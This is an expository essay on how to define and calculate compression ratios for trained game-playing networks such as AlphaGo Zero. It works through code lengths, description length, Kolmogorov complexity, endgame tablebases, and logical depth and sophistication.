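# Information compression in trained game-playing networks: what a compression ratio of the weights would measure

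## What does it mean to say that a game-playing network compresses?

A trained neural network that plays chess or Go is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the network, given a board position, returns good moves and a sound estimate of the result. The best-known examples are the networks used in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs DeepMind presented in 2017. Both reached superhuman strength from the rules alone, without human games.

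The weight file of a game-playing network typically holds tens of millions of weights. Chess and Go allow far more positions than any disk could list, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them. The network also plays well in positions that never came up in training, so the file cannot be a list of answers. It looks more like a short description of something long, which is why people say that the network compresses. The long thing might be the record of the training games, the right move for every possible position, or the weight file itself, which another program could perhaps shrink. These differ enormously in size, so a claim about how much the network compresses means little unless it is clear which one is meant.

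### How an AlphaZero-type network gets its weights

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as a function $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is all the weights. The policy $p$ assigns a probability to each move. The value $v$ estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).

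The program runs a tree search before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. It simulates many lines of play from the current position, and at each step it favours moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates that position and the next line begins. After the search, the program converts the visit counts of the available moves into a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move. Moves chosen using $\pi$ are usually much stronger than those chosen using the raw policy, so Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

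Self-play turns this improvement into training data. The program plays both sides of a game and draws every move from $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules settle the result $z$, and for each position along the way the program stores the triple $(s, \pi, z)$. Training then changes the weights so as to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search probabilities, and the third mildly penalizes large weights. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves that become the next targets.

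The finished weights are only part of the player. AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its top-rated move without search, while the full program reached 5,185. A 200-point Elo gap gives the stronger side about a 75% chance of winning, so with a gap of 2,130 points the weaker side practically never wins. The weights are specific to one game. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the training recipe is nearly the same.

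### Bits, entropy and code length

Suppose two evenly matched players finish a game of Go that cannot end in a draw, and a spectator wants to send the result to a friend. The message needs only one bit, which is 1 if Black won and 0 if White won.

Suppose that Black is much the stronger player, and that spectator and friend agreed beforehand on a prediction of 90% for Black. Information theory provides a code in which an outcome with probability $P$ takes $-\log_2 P$ bits. A win for Black then takes $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits, and a win for White takes $-\log_2 0.1$, or about 3.3 bits. If Black does win nine games in ten, the average is 0.47 bits a game, so a hundred results fit into about 47 bits, compared with 100 in the simple code. This average is the entropy of the result, which measures how unpredictable the result is.

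A worse prediction lengthens the code. If the two had settled on 99% for Black while Black still won only 90% of the games, each of Black's losses would take 6.6 bits to encode and the average would rise to 0.68 bits per game. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* shows that no code is shorter on average than the one built from the true probabilities, so a shorter average code means better prediction.

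A sender can't transmit 0.15 of a bit, but arithmetic coding can bring the average per event down to about that over a long message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities, and keeps the piece that matches what happened. The sender then divides that piece in the same way for the next event, and so on. If Black wins ten games, each with a predicted probability of 0.9, the remaining piece has width $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. Identifying a piece of that width takes about 1.5 bits, which is ten times 0.15. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message.

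The term $-\pi \cdot \log p$ in AlphaZero's loss function is, up to the base of the logarithm, the average code length of a move drawn from the search probabilities when the code is based on the policy. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and no prediction, naming the move takes $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. If the policy gives that move a probability of 50%, naming it takes 1 bit. When the search splits its visits evenly between two moves, even a perfect policy needs an average of 1 bit. The squared error on the value is also a code length if one treats the errors as normally distributed, as Grünwald does for curve fitting. Training to reduce this loss therefore shortens a code for the search's decisions.

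### Charging for the model

So far, we have assumed that the sender and receiver already share the predictor. If they don't, the sender must transmit it too. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) describe this problem using Alice, who has a set of inputs and their correct labels, and Bob, who has only the inputs. For a game network, the inputs would be positions and the labels would be the moves the search preferred. Alice can send the labels one by one, or she can train a network, send Bob the weights, and then send only the corrections he still needs.

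The second plan is a two-part code. Its description length, which in general means the number of bits that specify an object under a stated code, is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the model and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of the data once the model is available. Grünwald's illustration is a curve through scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to correct. For any $n$ points there is a polynomial of degree $n-1$ that passes through all of them, which leaves no errors, but it has as many coefficients as there were points. The shortest total lies somewhere between, with a fairly simple curve and small errors.

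Neural networks do very badly by this standard if one writes out the weights plainly. Blier and Ollivier consider a network with a million weights at 32 bits each, or 32 million bits. The labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, take 166,000 bits with no model, so sending the network first makes the message about 200 times longer. But the plain file is only one way to encode the network, and Blier and Ollivier count a model as good if at least one short encoding of it exists. Grünwald also sees the choice of encoding as the weak point of the two-part code, because $L(H)$ can be very large under one code and quite small under another, and the definition alone does not specify which to use.

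One solution is to allow any computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops, however long the program runs. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, even though they look random. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a compiler from one language to another has a fixed length. That constant is negligible for a weight file of many megabytes, but it might not be for something as short as the rules of Go.

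No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a given file, but in general there is no way to tell whether the latest one is close to the shortest. Every description length we measure in practice is therefore an upper bound, and we don't know how far it is above the true value. For self-taught players the gap could be vast, because their training data comes from short rules and a great deal of computation. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the source of the information in AlphaZero's weights "surprisingly tricky" to pin down.

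### Three meanings of the word

The most literal meaning is that the network helps compress data losslessly, for example game records from which a receiver must recover every move exactly. *Developer update* (2018), a note from the free chess server Lichess, starts from the observation that no chess position seems to allow more than 218 legal moves, so one byte per move is enough without any prediction. To shorten the records further, Lichess sorts the legal moves by a few crude rules, such as putting promotions first, then captures, and keeping valuable pieces off squares that pawns defend. Moves near the top of the list get short codes. In the starting position, the queen's pawn opening 1. d4 gets the three-bit code 100, which amounts to predicting it with a probability of one in eight. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out that any lossless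 method implicitly defines a probability model of its data. The Lichess sorting rules are in effect a very weak policy, and a trained policy network could replace them and shorten the codes.

Whether the network "compresses" the games depends on whether the size of its weights is counted. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures the code length of chess moves for a language model with a tool that rules out illegal moves. It assumes that the sender and receiver already have the model and the tool, so it counts only the encoded message. Delétang and colleagues report results for text both with and without the weights. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but the figure rose to 1,409% when the weights were included. For a network with 3.2 million weights, the two figures were 17.0% and 17.7%, so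 including the weights made little difference.

People who marvel at how much chess fits into one file are usually thinking of another kind of compression, the lossy storage of a function. The function assigns a good move and a fair evaluation to every position. A lookup table with a separate entry for each position would be too large for any existing storage. The weights approximate that table, giving answers that are good enough but don't reproduce it exactly. In this sense the weights are the compressed object, whereas in the coding of game records they are a tool or an overhead.

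The same function can also be stored in files of different sizes. DeepChess, a chess evaluation network, ran too slowly for practical play, so its developers trained a much smaller network to imitate its outputs. *DeepChess* (2017) reports that the small copy was comparable to the original, while a network of the same small size, trained from scratch, did much worse. The smaller file could hold the knowledge, but ordinary training at that size did not produce it.

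The remaining meaning is the one engineers use, which is compression of the weight file itself. The aim is to make an existing file smaller, either exactly, as a zip program does, or with some tolerated change in the network's behaviour. Exact methods gain little. Delétang and colleagues ran two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, on the weights of a 38-million-parameter network and reduced the file to 92.2% and 89.1% of its original size, respectively. The weights could still be highly redundant, because a zip program looks for repeated patterns of bytes and not all redundancy produces them.

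Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, show how large the redundancy in a network's weights might be. Suppose the weights of a toy network have $2^{20}$ possible settings, and $2^{12}$ of these fit the training data equally well. Specifying one particular setting takes 20 bits, but specifying any setting that works takes only about 8, because one in every $2^8$ settings works. The sender and receiver can draw settings from the same pseudorandom stream, and the sender transmits the number of the first draw that works, typically around the 256th. Real networks have many interchangeable settings (swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function), so Bernstein and Yue regard the number of weights as a bad proxy for the information in them.

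Blier and Ollivier distinguish encoding labels with a network's help from shrinking the network and from lossy compression of data. Success at one does not imply success at the others. A policy network might encode chess games in very few bits per move, yet the total, including its weights, could be larger than the games encoded without it. The same weight file may barely shrink under gzip and still be far shorter than the table of all positions it replaces.

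### The compression ratio

A compression ratio puts a number on any of these:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size in bits of what is described}}{\text{size in bits of its description}} .$$

A larger ratio means more compression. Many papers, including those by Delétang and colleagues and by Blier and Ollivier, report the inverse, so readers need to check which form a paper uses. Inverted, gzip's 92.2% becomes a ratio of 1.08, and Llama 2's 8.9% becomes about 11, or 0.07 with the weights included.

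| Meaning of "compresses" | What is described | Its description | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding game data | A list of moves or results | The coded list, with or without the weights | Every move, exactly |
| Storing a function | An answer for every position | The weights | Playing strength, within a stated loss |
| Shrinking the file | The weight file | A smaller file | Every bit, or playing strength within a stated loss |

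Three choices determine the compression ratio. One of them, the choice of code, is easy to overlook because it affects both the original size and the compressed size. The chess move Nf3 takes 24 bits as three characters of text and 8 bits as an index into the list of legal moves. *Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move*, a post by a programmer with a large store of opening lines, reaches the figure in its title. For a move like Nf3, the ratio is then about 6.5 if the original is text and 2.2 if it is the list index. The programmer also saved around 10% by replacing the Huffman code that Lichess uses, which uses a whole number of bits for each move, with arithmetic coding, so the ratio can rise even if the predictions don't improve.

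The code must also be fixed in advance. Grünwald remarks that anyone who has already seen a sequence can design a code that writes it as a single "1", which makes the compression ratio impressive but meaningless. If the code is chosen beforehand, the chance that it shortens a random string by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

Distortion is the loss of accuracy or playing strength that one accepts. It is zero for game records, but for a stored function someone has to set it, and the ratio depends heavily on the level chosen. Qin and Zhang define the requirement by listing the observations that matter and accepting any reconstruction that agrees with the original on all of them. For a chess network, the list might contain the top move in each of 10,000 test positions, or only the score of a long match. A looser list can allow a higher ratio. At the loosest extreme, a player that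 picks legal moves at random is acceptable, and because it needs no weights, its ratio is infinite. AlphaGo Zero's network without search is a lossy substitute for the full program, with a distortion of 2,130 Elo points. Its distortion relative to perfect play is unknown because nobody has the perfect table for Go.

The numerator of the compression ratio is the hardest part to settle. For the same weight file, the number divided by the size of the weights could be the size of the self-play records, the size of only the search probabilities and game results used as training targets, or the size of a hypothetical table of every legal position. The table would be many orders of magnitude larger than either of the other two.

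## What should the size of the weights be compared with?

AlphaGo Zero's first full training run is a good worked example because DeepMind published its main quantities. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. The ratios below are calculated, not measured, from the description by Silver and colleagues and a few added assumptions.

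### Counting the weights and the data

Most of the network's weights are in convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the board. Each main layer has 256 filters, and each filter has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of the 256 input channels, so one layer holds 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. A residual block contains two such layers, so 20 blocks hold 23.6 million. The first layer adds 39,000, the normalization steps 21,000, and the parts that compute the policy and the value 355,000, for a total of 24.0 million weights. Assuming 32 bits per weight, the file takes about 770 million bits, or 96 megabytes.

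The paper's main text gives 20 residual blocks, but its methods section describes one plain convolutional block followed by 19 residual ones, which would make 22.8 million weights. The 5% difference hardly matters here.

For the data, the assumptions are as follows:

- A game lasts 200 moves, which makes 980 million positions in all. (The program resigned clearly lost games, and no game could go beyond 722 moves.)
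- A move takes 8.5 bits, or $\log_2 362$, because there are 361 points and the option to pass. This code makes no predictions.
- A board takes 572 bits, or $361 \times \log_2 3$, because each point is empty, black or white.
- A result takes 1 bit.

| What is described | Bits per item | Total bits | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of all games | 1 per game | 4.9 million | 0.006 |
| Moves of the last 500,000 games | 8.5 per move | 850 million | 1.1 |
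| Moves of all games | 8.5 per move | 8.3 billion | 11 |
| Every board written out | 572 per position | 560 billion | 730 |
| Search probabilities, upper limit | 1,350 per position | 1.3 trillion | 1,700 |
| Inputs as the network reads them | 6,137 per position | 6.0 trillion | 7,800 |
| One move for every legal position | 8.5 per position | about $10^{171}$ | about $10^{162}$ |

The last row assumes that one in a hundred of the $3^{361}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{172}$, possible board arrangements is legal. Even this underestimates the size of the full function, because Go forbids repeated positions, so the right move can depend on earlier boards.

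### Why the ratios differ so much

The ratio rises from 11 to 730 when the weights are compared with the boards instead of the moves, although the games and the network are the same. Anyone who has the moves and the rules can replay each game and recover every board. Writing the boards out adds more than 550 billion bits but no information, so the extra compression comes from the rules of Go. The network's actual input is even more repetitive. It is 17 grids of zeros and ones that show the last eight boards and whose turn it is, so most boards appear in eight successive inputs. Silver and colleagues also trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position. Counting all eight versions of each input would raise the ratio to about 63,000.

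The results also follow from the moves. The rules score the final board, and if a game ends by resignation, the loser is the side whose turn it was. But the search probabilities $\pi$ add information that the moves don't contain. Each position has its own $\pi$, while all the positions in a game share a one-bit result. Specifying an arbitrary division of the search's 1,600 visits among 362 moves takes about 1,350 bits. The real figure must be much lower, because a search that puts nearly all its visits on two or three moves takes few bits to describe.

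That limit should also be lowered because, after move 30 of each game, the program sharpened $\pi$ until practically all the probability was on the most-visited move. If the stored targets follow the published formula, those after move 30 add nothing to the record of moves. Only 30 sets of probabilities per game are then informative, which lowers the upper limit from 1,700 to about 260. Game results, by contrast, supply at most 0.2 bits per weight.

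More self-play raises the ratio whether or not the player improves. Another 4.9 million games of training would have doubled the ratio for moves to 22. Silver and colleagues ran a second, 40-day training with 29 million games and a network of 40 blocks, or about 48 million weights. Under the same assumptions, its ratio for moves is 32. The resulting player was stronger, but the ratio rose because the number of games grew sixfold while the number of weights only doubled.

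The full record also contains many games that the finished network should not reproduce. Training began with random moves, which a good policy would encode badly. Each training batch came from the latest 500,000 games, so older games dropped out. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.5 positions drawn for every one played. If play and training both went at a steady pace, nearly a quarter of the positions played were never drawn.

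For a claim about what the weights retain, the recent moves and search probabilities therefore seem the most defensible numerator. The loss measures how well the network predicts the search, and these games come from players close to the final one in strength. For moves alone the ratio is about 1.1, so the record is hardly larger than the weight file. A policy that predicted the moves well would shorten the record further and push the ratio below 1. (One could also compare the weights with the rules and the training program that generated all of this, which are far shorter.)

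The denominator is also a problem, because the architecture determines the plain size of the file. The weights already took up 770 million bits before the first game, when they were random numbers. Silver and colleagues also trained the same architecture on human games from the KGS Go server. That network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one (54.3% correct against 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within its first 24 hours of training. Both networks have the same number of weights, so the plain file size does not reflect these differences. Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 would double every ratio in the table, whether or not the player kept its strength.

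### A proposed capacity of 2,552 bits

Zhang, Chen and Peng (2018), in *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero*, propose a quite different quantity. They model self-play as communication: each player sends moves over a channel, the board, and tries to decode the other's intentions. The information that a player recovers from its environment is its "intelligence entropy", and the most it could recover is the "intelligence capacity". For Go, they bound this capacity by

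$$\log_2(361!) \approx 2{,}552 \text{ bits}.$$

There are 361! orders in which to fill the 361 points of a Go board, one point at a time. Specifying one of these orders takes 2,552 bits, or about 7 bits per move. AlphaGo Zero's weight file is 300,000 times larger than that, but this doesn't show that the file is too large, because 2,552 bits is not the information content of perfect Go.

The board has at most $3^{361}$ states, not the 361! that Zhang and colleagues describe, and identifying one takes only 572 bits. Although they allow for the rules excluding some moves, 361! is not an upper limit on the number of possible games either. Captures free up points for new stones, so a game can run well past 361 moves.

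A bigger problem is that a strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, and one order of moves doesn't. A player who has memorized a perfect game knows what to do only until the opponent deviates from it. A table of all the replies takes the $10^{171}$ bits in the last row above. A program may describe them in far fewer bits, but the number can't be worked out from the size of the board.

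The capacity is also the same for every player, because its derivation uses no weights, training data or games. It is 2,552 bits for both an untrained network and a superhuman one, and it would be the same for a player of Gomoku (five in a row), a very different game, on the same board. Zhang and colleagues suggest plotting how much information the two players exchange as learning proceeds, which might distinguish one training run from another, but they offer only illustrative curves and leave AlphaZero's curves to a later version.

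The number could be used as a rough estimate of the size of one long game's record. With 4.9 million such games, it would give a compression ratio of 16, close to the 11 found for the moves in 200-move games.

### Chess positions with explicit labels

In supervised learning the numerator is easier to define, because the questions and answers are fixed before training starts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built such a dataset for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, with 50 milliseconds for each. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took 8,864 days of computing time, spread over many machines.

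They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the labels. The network assigns a probability to each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%. To play, the program evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value, with no further search.

Naming one of 128 intervals takes 7 bits, so all the labels together take about 107 billion bits before any compression. Assuming 32 bits per weight again, the ratios for the three main networks are:

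| Weights | Ratio of labels to weights | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 370 | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 25 | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 12 | 2,299 | 95.4% |

The smallest network has by far the highest ratio and plays the weakest chess, as expected with lossy compression. With the time limit used for the labels, Stockfish reached a rating of 2,711 in the same tournament and solved 99.8% of the puzzles. In separate experiments, a network with 9 million weights chose Stockfish's top-ranked move in about 63% of test positions. None of these networks can reproduce the labels exactly, so a ratio of 370 doesn't mean that 107 billion bits can be recovered from a 36-megabyte file.

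The ratio depends on the choice of label. Ruoss and colleagues also had Stockfish evaluate each position as a whole, which gives one label per position instead of about 29. With those labels, the ratio for the largest network would be 0.43 instead of 12. The two sets of labels overlap heavily, since the value of a position is roughly the value of its best move. Seven bits per label is an overestimate, because the labels for different moves in one position are related and a good code would use that to store them in fewer bits.

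Ruoss and colleagues think the networks do not simply memorize the labels, because almost every game soon reaches positions that never occurred before. In their test set, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from openings, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions did. Memorization did become a problem with only 10,000 training games, when networks of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, meaning that they fitted the training labels at the expense of new positions. With 100,000 games, they no longer did. If the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of games, the ratio of label bits to weight bits for a 7-million-weight network was about 0.5 with 10,000 games and 5 with 100,000. Two dataset sizes are too few to establish a boundary at a ratio of 1, and any boundary would move with the 32 bits per weight and 7 bits per label assumed here.

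The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In addition to the weights, the player used a check for draws by repetition, and it used Stockfish when its five best moves all seemed to win, to avoid switching between winning plans. A strict accounting would include this help, as it would include AlphaGo Zero's search.

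Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero's chess network, which has 27.6 million weights and learned from 44 million self-play games. It scored 1,992 when it used only its value estimates to choose moves, about the same as the transformer with a third as many weights. They warn against reading much into comparisons between such different systems (AlphaZero's network sees the history of the game, for instance). Still, the number of weights alone seems unlikely to measure how much chess knowledge a network has.

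### Endgames, where the complete table exists

The table of perfect answers is hypothetical for full games of chess or Go, but it exists for chess positions with few pieces. A program builds it by starting from the final positions and working backwards, marking each earlier position as won, drawn or lost with perfect play. The resulting endgame tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible. For the positions covered, one can therefore compare a short description with the real function and check every answer.

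The endgame of king and rook against king is a small example. In *Lossless compression via two-level logic minimization*, Gomboc and Shelton encode each position in 19 bits, six for the square of each piece and one for the side to move. Many of the 524,288 combinations are impossible, and many others are mirror images or rotations of each other, so only 27,212 need an answer. A method from circuit design then merges the table's entries into rules, each of which fixes some of the 19 bits, leaves the rest free, and gives the result for every position that matches. This reduced the table to 155 rules with no errors.

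Each rule takes about 33 bits, since each of the 19 input bits can be 0, 1 or free and three more bits give the result. All 155 rules take about 5,100 bits. Listing the results of the 27,212 positions separately, at $\log_2 3$ bits each, takes about 43,000 bits, so the compression ratio is about 8. If the list had an entry for every combination of input bits, including the impossible ones, the ratio would be about 160. As with the Go boards, most of that apparent compression would come from removing waste in the original list.

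*Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* (Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to all endgames with three to five pieces. They used five outcomes instead of three because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Their baseline was a flat file with a place for every combination of squares, which they compared with general-purpose compression methods and with Syzygy, the format that most chess programs use.

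| Method | Size (MiB) | Ratio to flat file | Lookup time relative to flat file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat file | 113,121 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision graph | 1,377 | 82 | 1.1 |
| Decision diagram | 786 | 144 | 1.2 |
| Logic rules | 637 | 178 | 2.8 |
| Syzygy | 378 | 299 | 13 |

The ratio of 299 for Syzygy also overstates the compression. More than 90% of the combinations in the flat file need no answer, and the file's size implies 4 bits per entry, although five outcomes need only 2.3. Correcting for both reduces the flat file to at most 6,600 MiB and Syzygy's ratio to about 17.

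Syzygy also gains some of its advantage from search. If a position allows a capture, the table may store a false value if that value compresses better. The program that reads the table then has to play out the captures, look up the resulting positions and work back to the true result. Gomboc and colleagues did not test how much space this saves. They suggest measuring it by either removing the search from Syzygy or adding it to the other methods. Syzygy lookups took 13 times as long as lookups in the flat file. So even an exact table can be smaller if the program that reads it does more computation. AlphaGo Zero's network relies on search in a similar way, although the answers there remain approximate.

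A neural network could replace such a table exactly if it came with a list of corrections for its errors, as in the two-part code. Syzygy uses about 0.13 bits per real position, if a tenth of the combinations are real. The list would have to identify each position the network gets wrong and give the right result. If the errors follow no pattern, the list alone would take as much space as Syzygy at an error rate of about 1.5%. The weights take space too, so the network would need a lower error rate than that to match Syzygy. A network that made no errors would take less space than Syzygy only if it had fewer than 99 million 32-bit weights.

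Published attempts fall well short of that. *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem* (2021) reports 62.3% accuracy for a neural network and 79.3% for a decision forest, which combines many simple decision trees. The comparison with Syzygy is loose, because the reported averages imply 18 classes instead of Syzygy's five. But the forest's better result suggests that a network is not necessarily the most suitable description of an endgame.

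*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests networks whose weights were derived by hand instead of trained. One of them plays king and rook against king. It mated one perfect defender from 61.8% of the 175,168 winning positions, but could force mate against every possible defence from only 8.7%. The same weights thus have a moderate or a very high distortion, depending on the test. A variant played perfectly by reading out a stored table of distances to mate, and succeeded from every position within the theoretical maximum of 16 moves. We can't infer from these results how well a trained network would do.

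Larger endgames make approximation more attractive. According to Gomboc and Shelton, the Syzygy tables of wins, draws and losses take 67.8 GiB for six pieces and 8.5 TiB for seven. They don't expect eight-piece tables to fit on ordinary hardware soon without better compression. The full set up to seven pieces, including the tables that help a player finish off a win, takes 17 TiB. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network takes about 1 GB, roughly a 17,000th of that, and gives an answer for positions with any number of pieces, though often not the best one.

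A program far smaller than 17 TiB can also describe these endgames exactly. It contains the rules of chess and regenerates all the tables by working backwards from the final positions. Running it takes a lot of computation, however, and the first seven-piece tables required a supercomputer.

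## Where does the information in a self-taught network come from?

Like an endgame table, a network that learned purely from self-play is a large file that a short program can regenerate. To repeat AlphaGo Zero's training, a program needs only the rules of Go, the training code and a random seed, which is the number a pseudorandom generator starts from. The seed determines everything in training that appears random, such as the initial weights and the moves drawn from the search probabilities. If the computer performs the same operations in the same order, the same seed produces the same games and the same final weights.

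### A short program that outputs the weights

Finzi and colleagues estimate that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, put the code for a network that is strong at Go at a few computer screens. That code relies on much longer libraries for its arithmetic, so suppose that the complete program takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits. It follows that

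$$K(\text{weights}) \le |\text{rules}| + |\text{training code}| + |\text{seed}| + c \approx 8 \text{ million bits},$$

where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ a small constant that depends on the programming language. The weight file takes 770 million bits, so the program compresses it by a factor of nearly 100 without changing a single weight.

The entropy of the weights is lower still. With a random 64-bit seed, the program can output at most $2^{64}$ different files, so their entropy is at most 64 bits. Both limits follow from general rules. For any fixed procedure $f$,

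$$H(f(X)) \le H(X) \quad \text{and} \quad K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c .$$

Running a procedure on some data can't add more information than it takes to write the procedure down. Taken at face value, this means that three days of self-play added no information beyond what was already in the rules, the code and the seed. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion clearly leaves out something important, since the network ended up superhuman.

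One practical objection is that large training runs are not exactly repeatable. DeepMind spread self-play over many machines, and small delays affect which games reach the training process first. Delays can also change the order in which processors add numbers, which can slightly change the sum because of rounding. An exact rerun would need a log of this timing. Recording the order in which 4.9 million games arrived takes at most $\log_2(4.9 \text{ million}!)$, or about 100 million bits, and the timing inside the processors would add to that. But the log would contain no knowledge of Go, and a slower run on one machine, in a fixed order, would not need it. The weights from that run would differ from DeepMind's, but there is no reason to expect them to play worse, and the bound of 8 million bits applies to them.

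The network that DeepMind trained on human games has no comparable bound, because a program that recreates it must either contain those games or generate them. By this measure, the self-taught network may well hold less information, even though it plays better.

Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a perfect Go player would contain far less information than AlphaGo Zero's imperfect network, because a short program can compute perfect play from the rules. The rules give the value of a finished game. The value of any earlier position is the best value that the player to move can reach, assuming that the opponent chooses in the same way. Minimax search applies this definition down to the end of every possible game, and the program fits on about a page. It finishes almost at once for tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. It would never finish in practice for Go, but Kolmogorov complexity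 does not depend on running time. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the table of one move for every position, at $10^{171}$ bits, has a compression ratio of $10^{167}$.

Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, whereas there is no known compact way to express the instantaneous value of a Go position. Minimax is compact but far from instantaneous. Lillicrap and Kording explain the size of trained networks mainly by the complexity of the world, which supplies facts that no short rule predicts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil. This explanation works for image recognition, but a self-taught Go network never received such facts.

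### Logical depth and sophistication

Long before AlphaZero, theorists wanted a measure that distinguished structure from both randomness and shortness. Kolmogorov complexity can't do this because it is highest for random coin flips, which have no structure.

The physicist Charles Bennett rejected the ability to carry out any computation as a measure of a system's complexity, because it does not distinguish a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which the behaviour has actually occurred. AlphaGo Zero's training program before its first run differs from the finished weights in this way. Bennett's alternative, logical depth, is roughly the number of steps the shortest programs for an object take to produce it. *Organized Complexity* (2016) describes logical depth as the object's "computational content", as opposed to its information content.

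The definition has to include programs that are slightly longer than the shortest. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) gives the example of a pattern that emerges from a very simple starting position after an exponentially long time. If a slightly more complicated start leads to the same pattern quickly, the long computation was unnecessary and the pattern is not deep. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) gives the formal version. The depth of $x$ at significance level $\epsilon$ is

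$$\min\{t : m_t(x)/m(x) \ge \epsilon\} .$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability that a program made of random bits outputs $x$, and $m_t(x)$ is the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so short programs contribute most of the total. A string of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out.

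The trained weights appear to be deep. With 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero's self-play took about 1.6 trillion network evaluations. Each evaluation takes about 8.5 billion multiplications, because the network applies nearly every weight at each of the 361 board points. The short program therefore needs about $10^{22}$ multiplications, while the fast one, which just copies the file, is 100 times longer. A program that is both short and fast could still exist, in which case the weights would be shallow.

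Depth also obeys Bennett's slow growth law, by which a quick process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. This fits self-play, where the weights improve over hundreds of thousands of small steps. But depth is measured in computation steps, not bits, so it can't be part of a compression ratio. It can also miss organization that comes from a long description rather than a long computation, as *A Unified Paradigm* points out. For example, a large chess program written by hand would be shallow if no program much shorter than itself could generate it.

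Sophistication stays with bits. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) traces the idea to Kolmogorov in 1973. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes it as formalizing the amount of planning that went into a string, while depth formalizes how much the string has evolved. The approach is a two-part code in which only the model counts. One version looks for the simplest set $S$ of which $x$ is a typical member:

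$$\min_S \{K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2 |S| - c\} .$$

The condition requires that, once $S$ is known, no description of $x$ is much shorter than its number in a list of $S$'s members. For a string of coin flips, $S$ is the set of all strings of that length, which is easy to describe. For a string of ones, $S$ can be the set containing only that string, which is just as easy to describe. Both strings therefore have low sophistication.

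The weights have low sophistication too. The set that contains only the weight file meets the condition, and the training program describes that set, so the limit of 8 million bits applies again. The value must be far lower than that. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) links the two measures through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This function eventually outgrows every computable function. Up to small differences in precision, a string's depth is the Busy Beaver function of its sophistication, so a highly sophisticated string takes far more than $10^{22}$ steps to produce, which is longer than any real computer could run.

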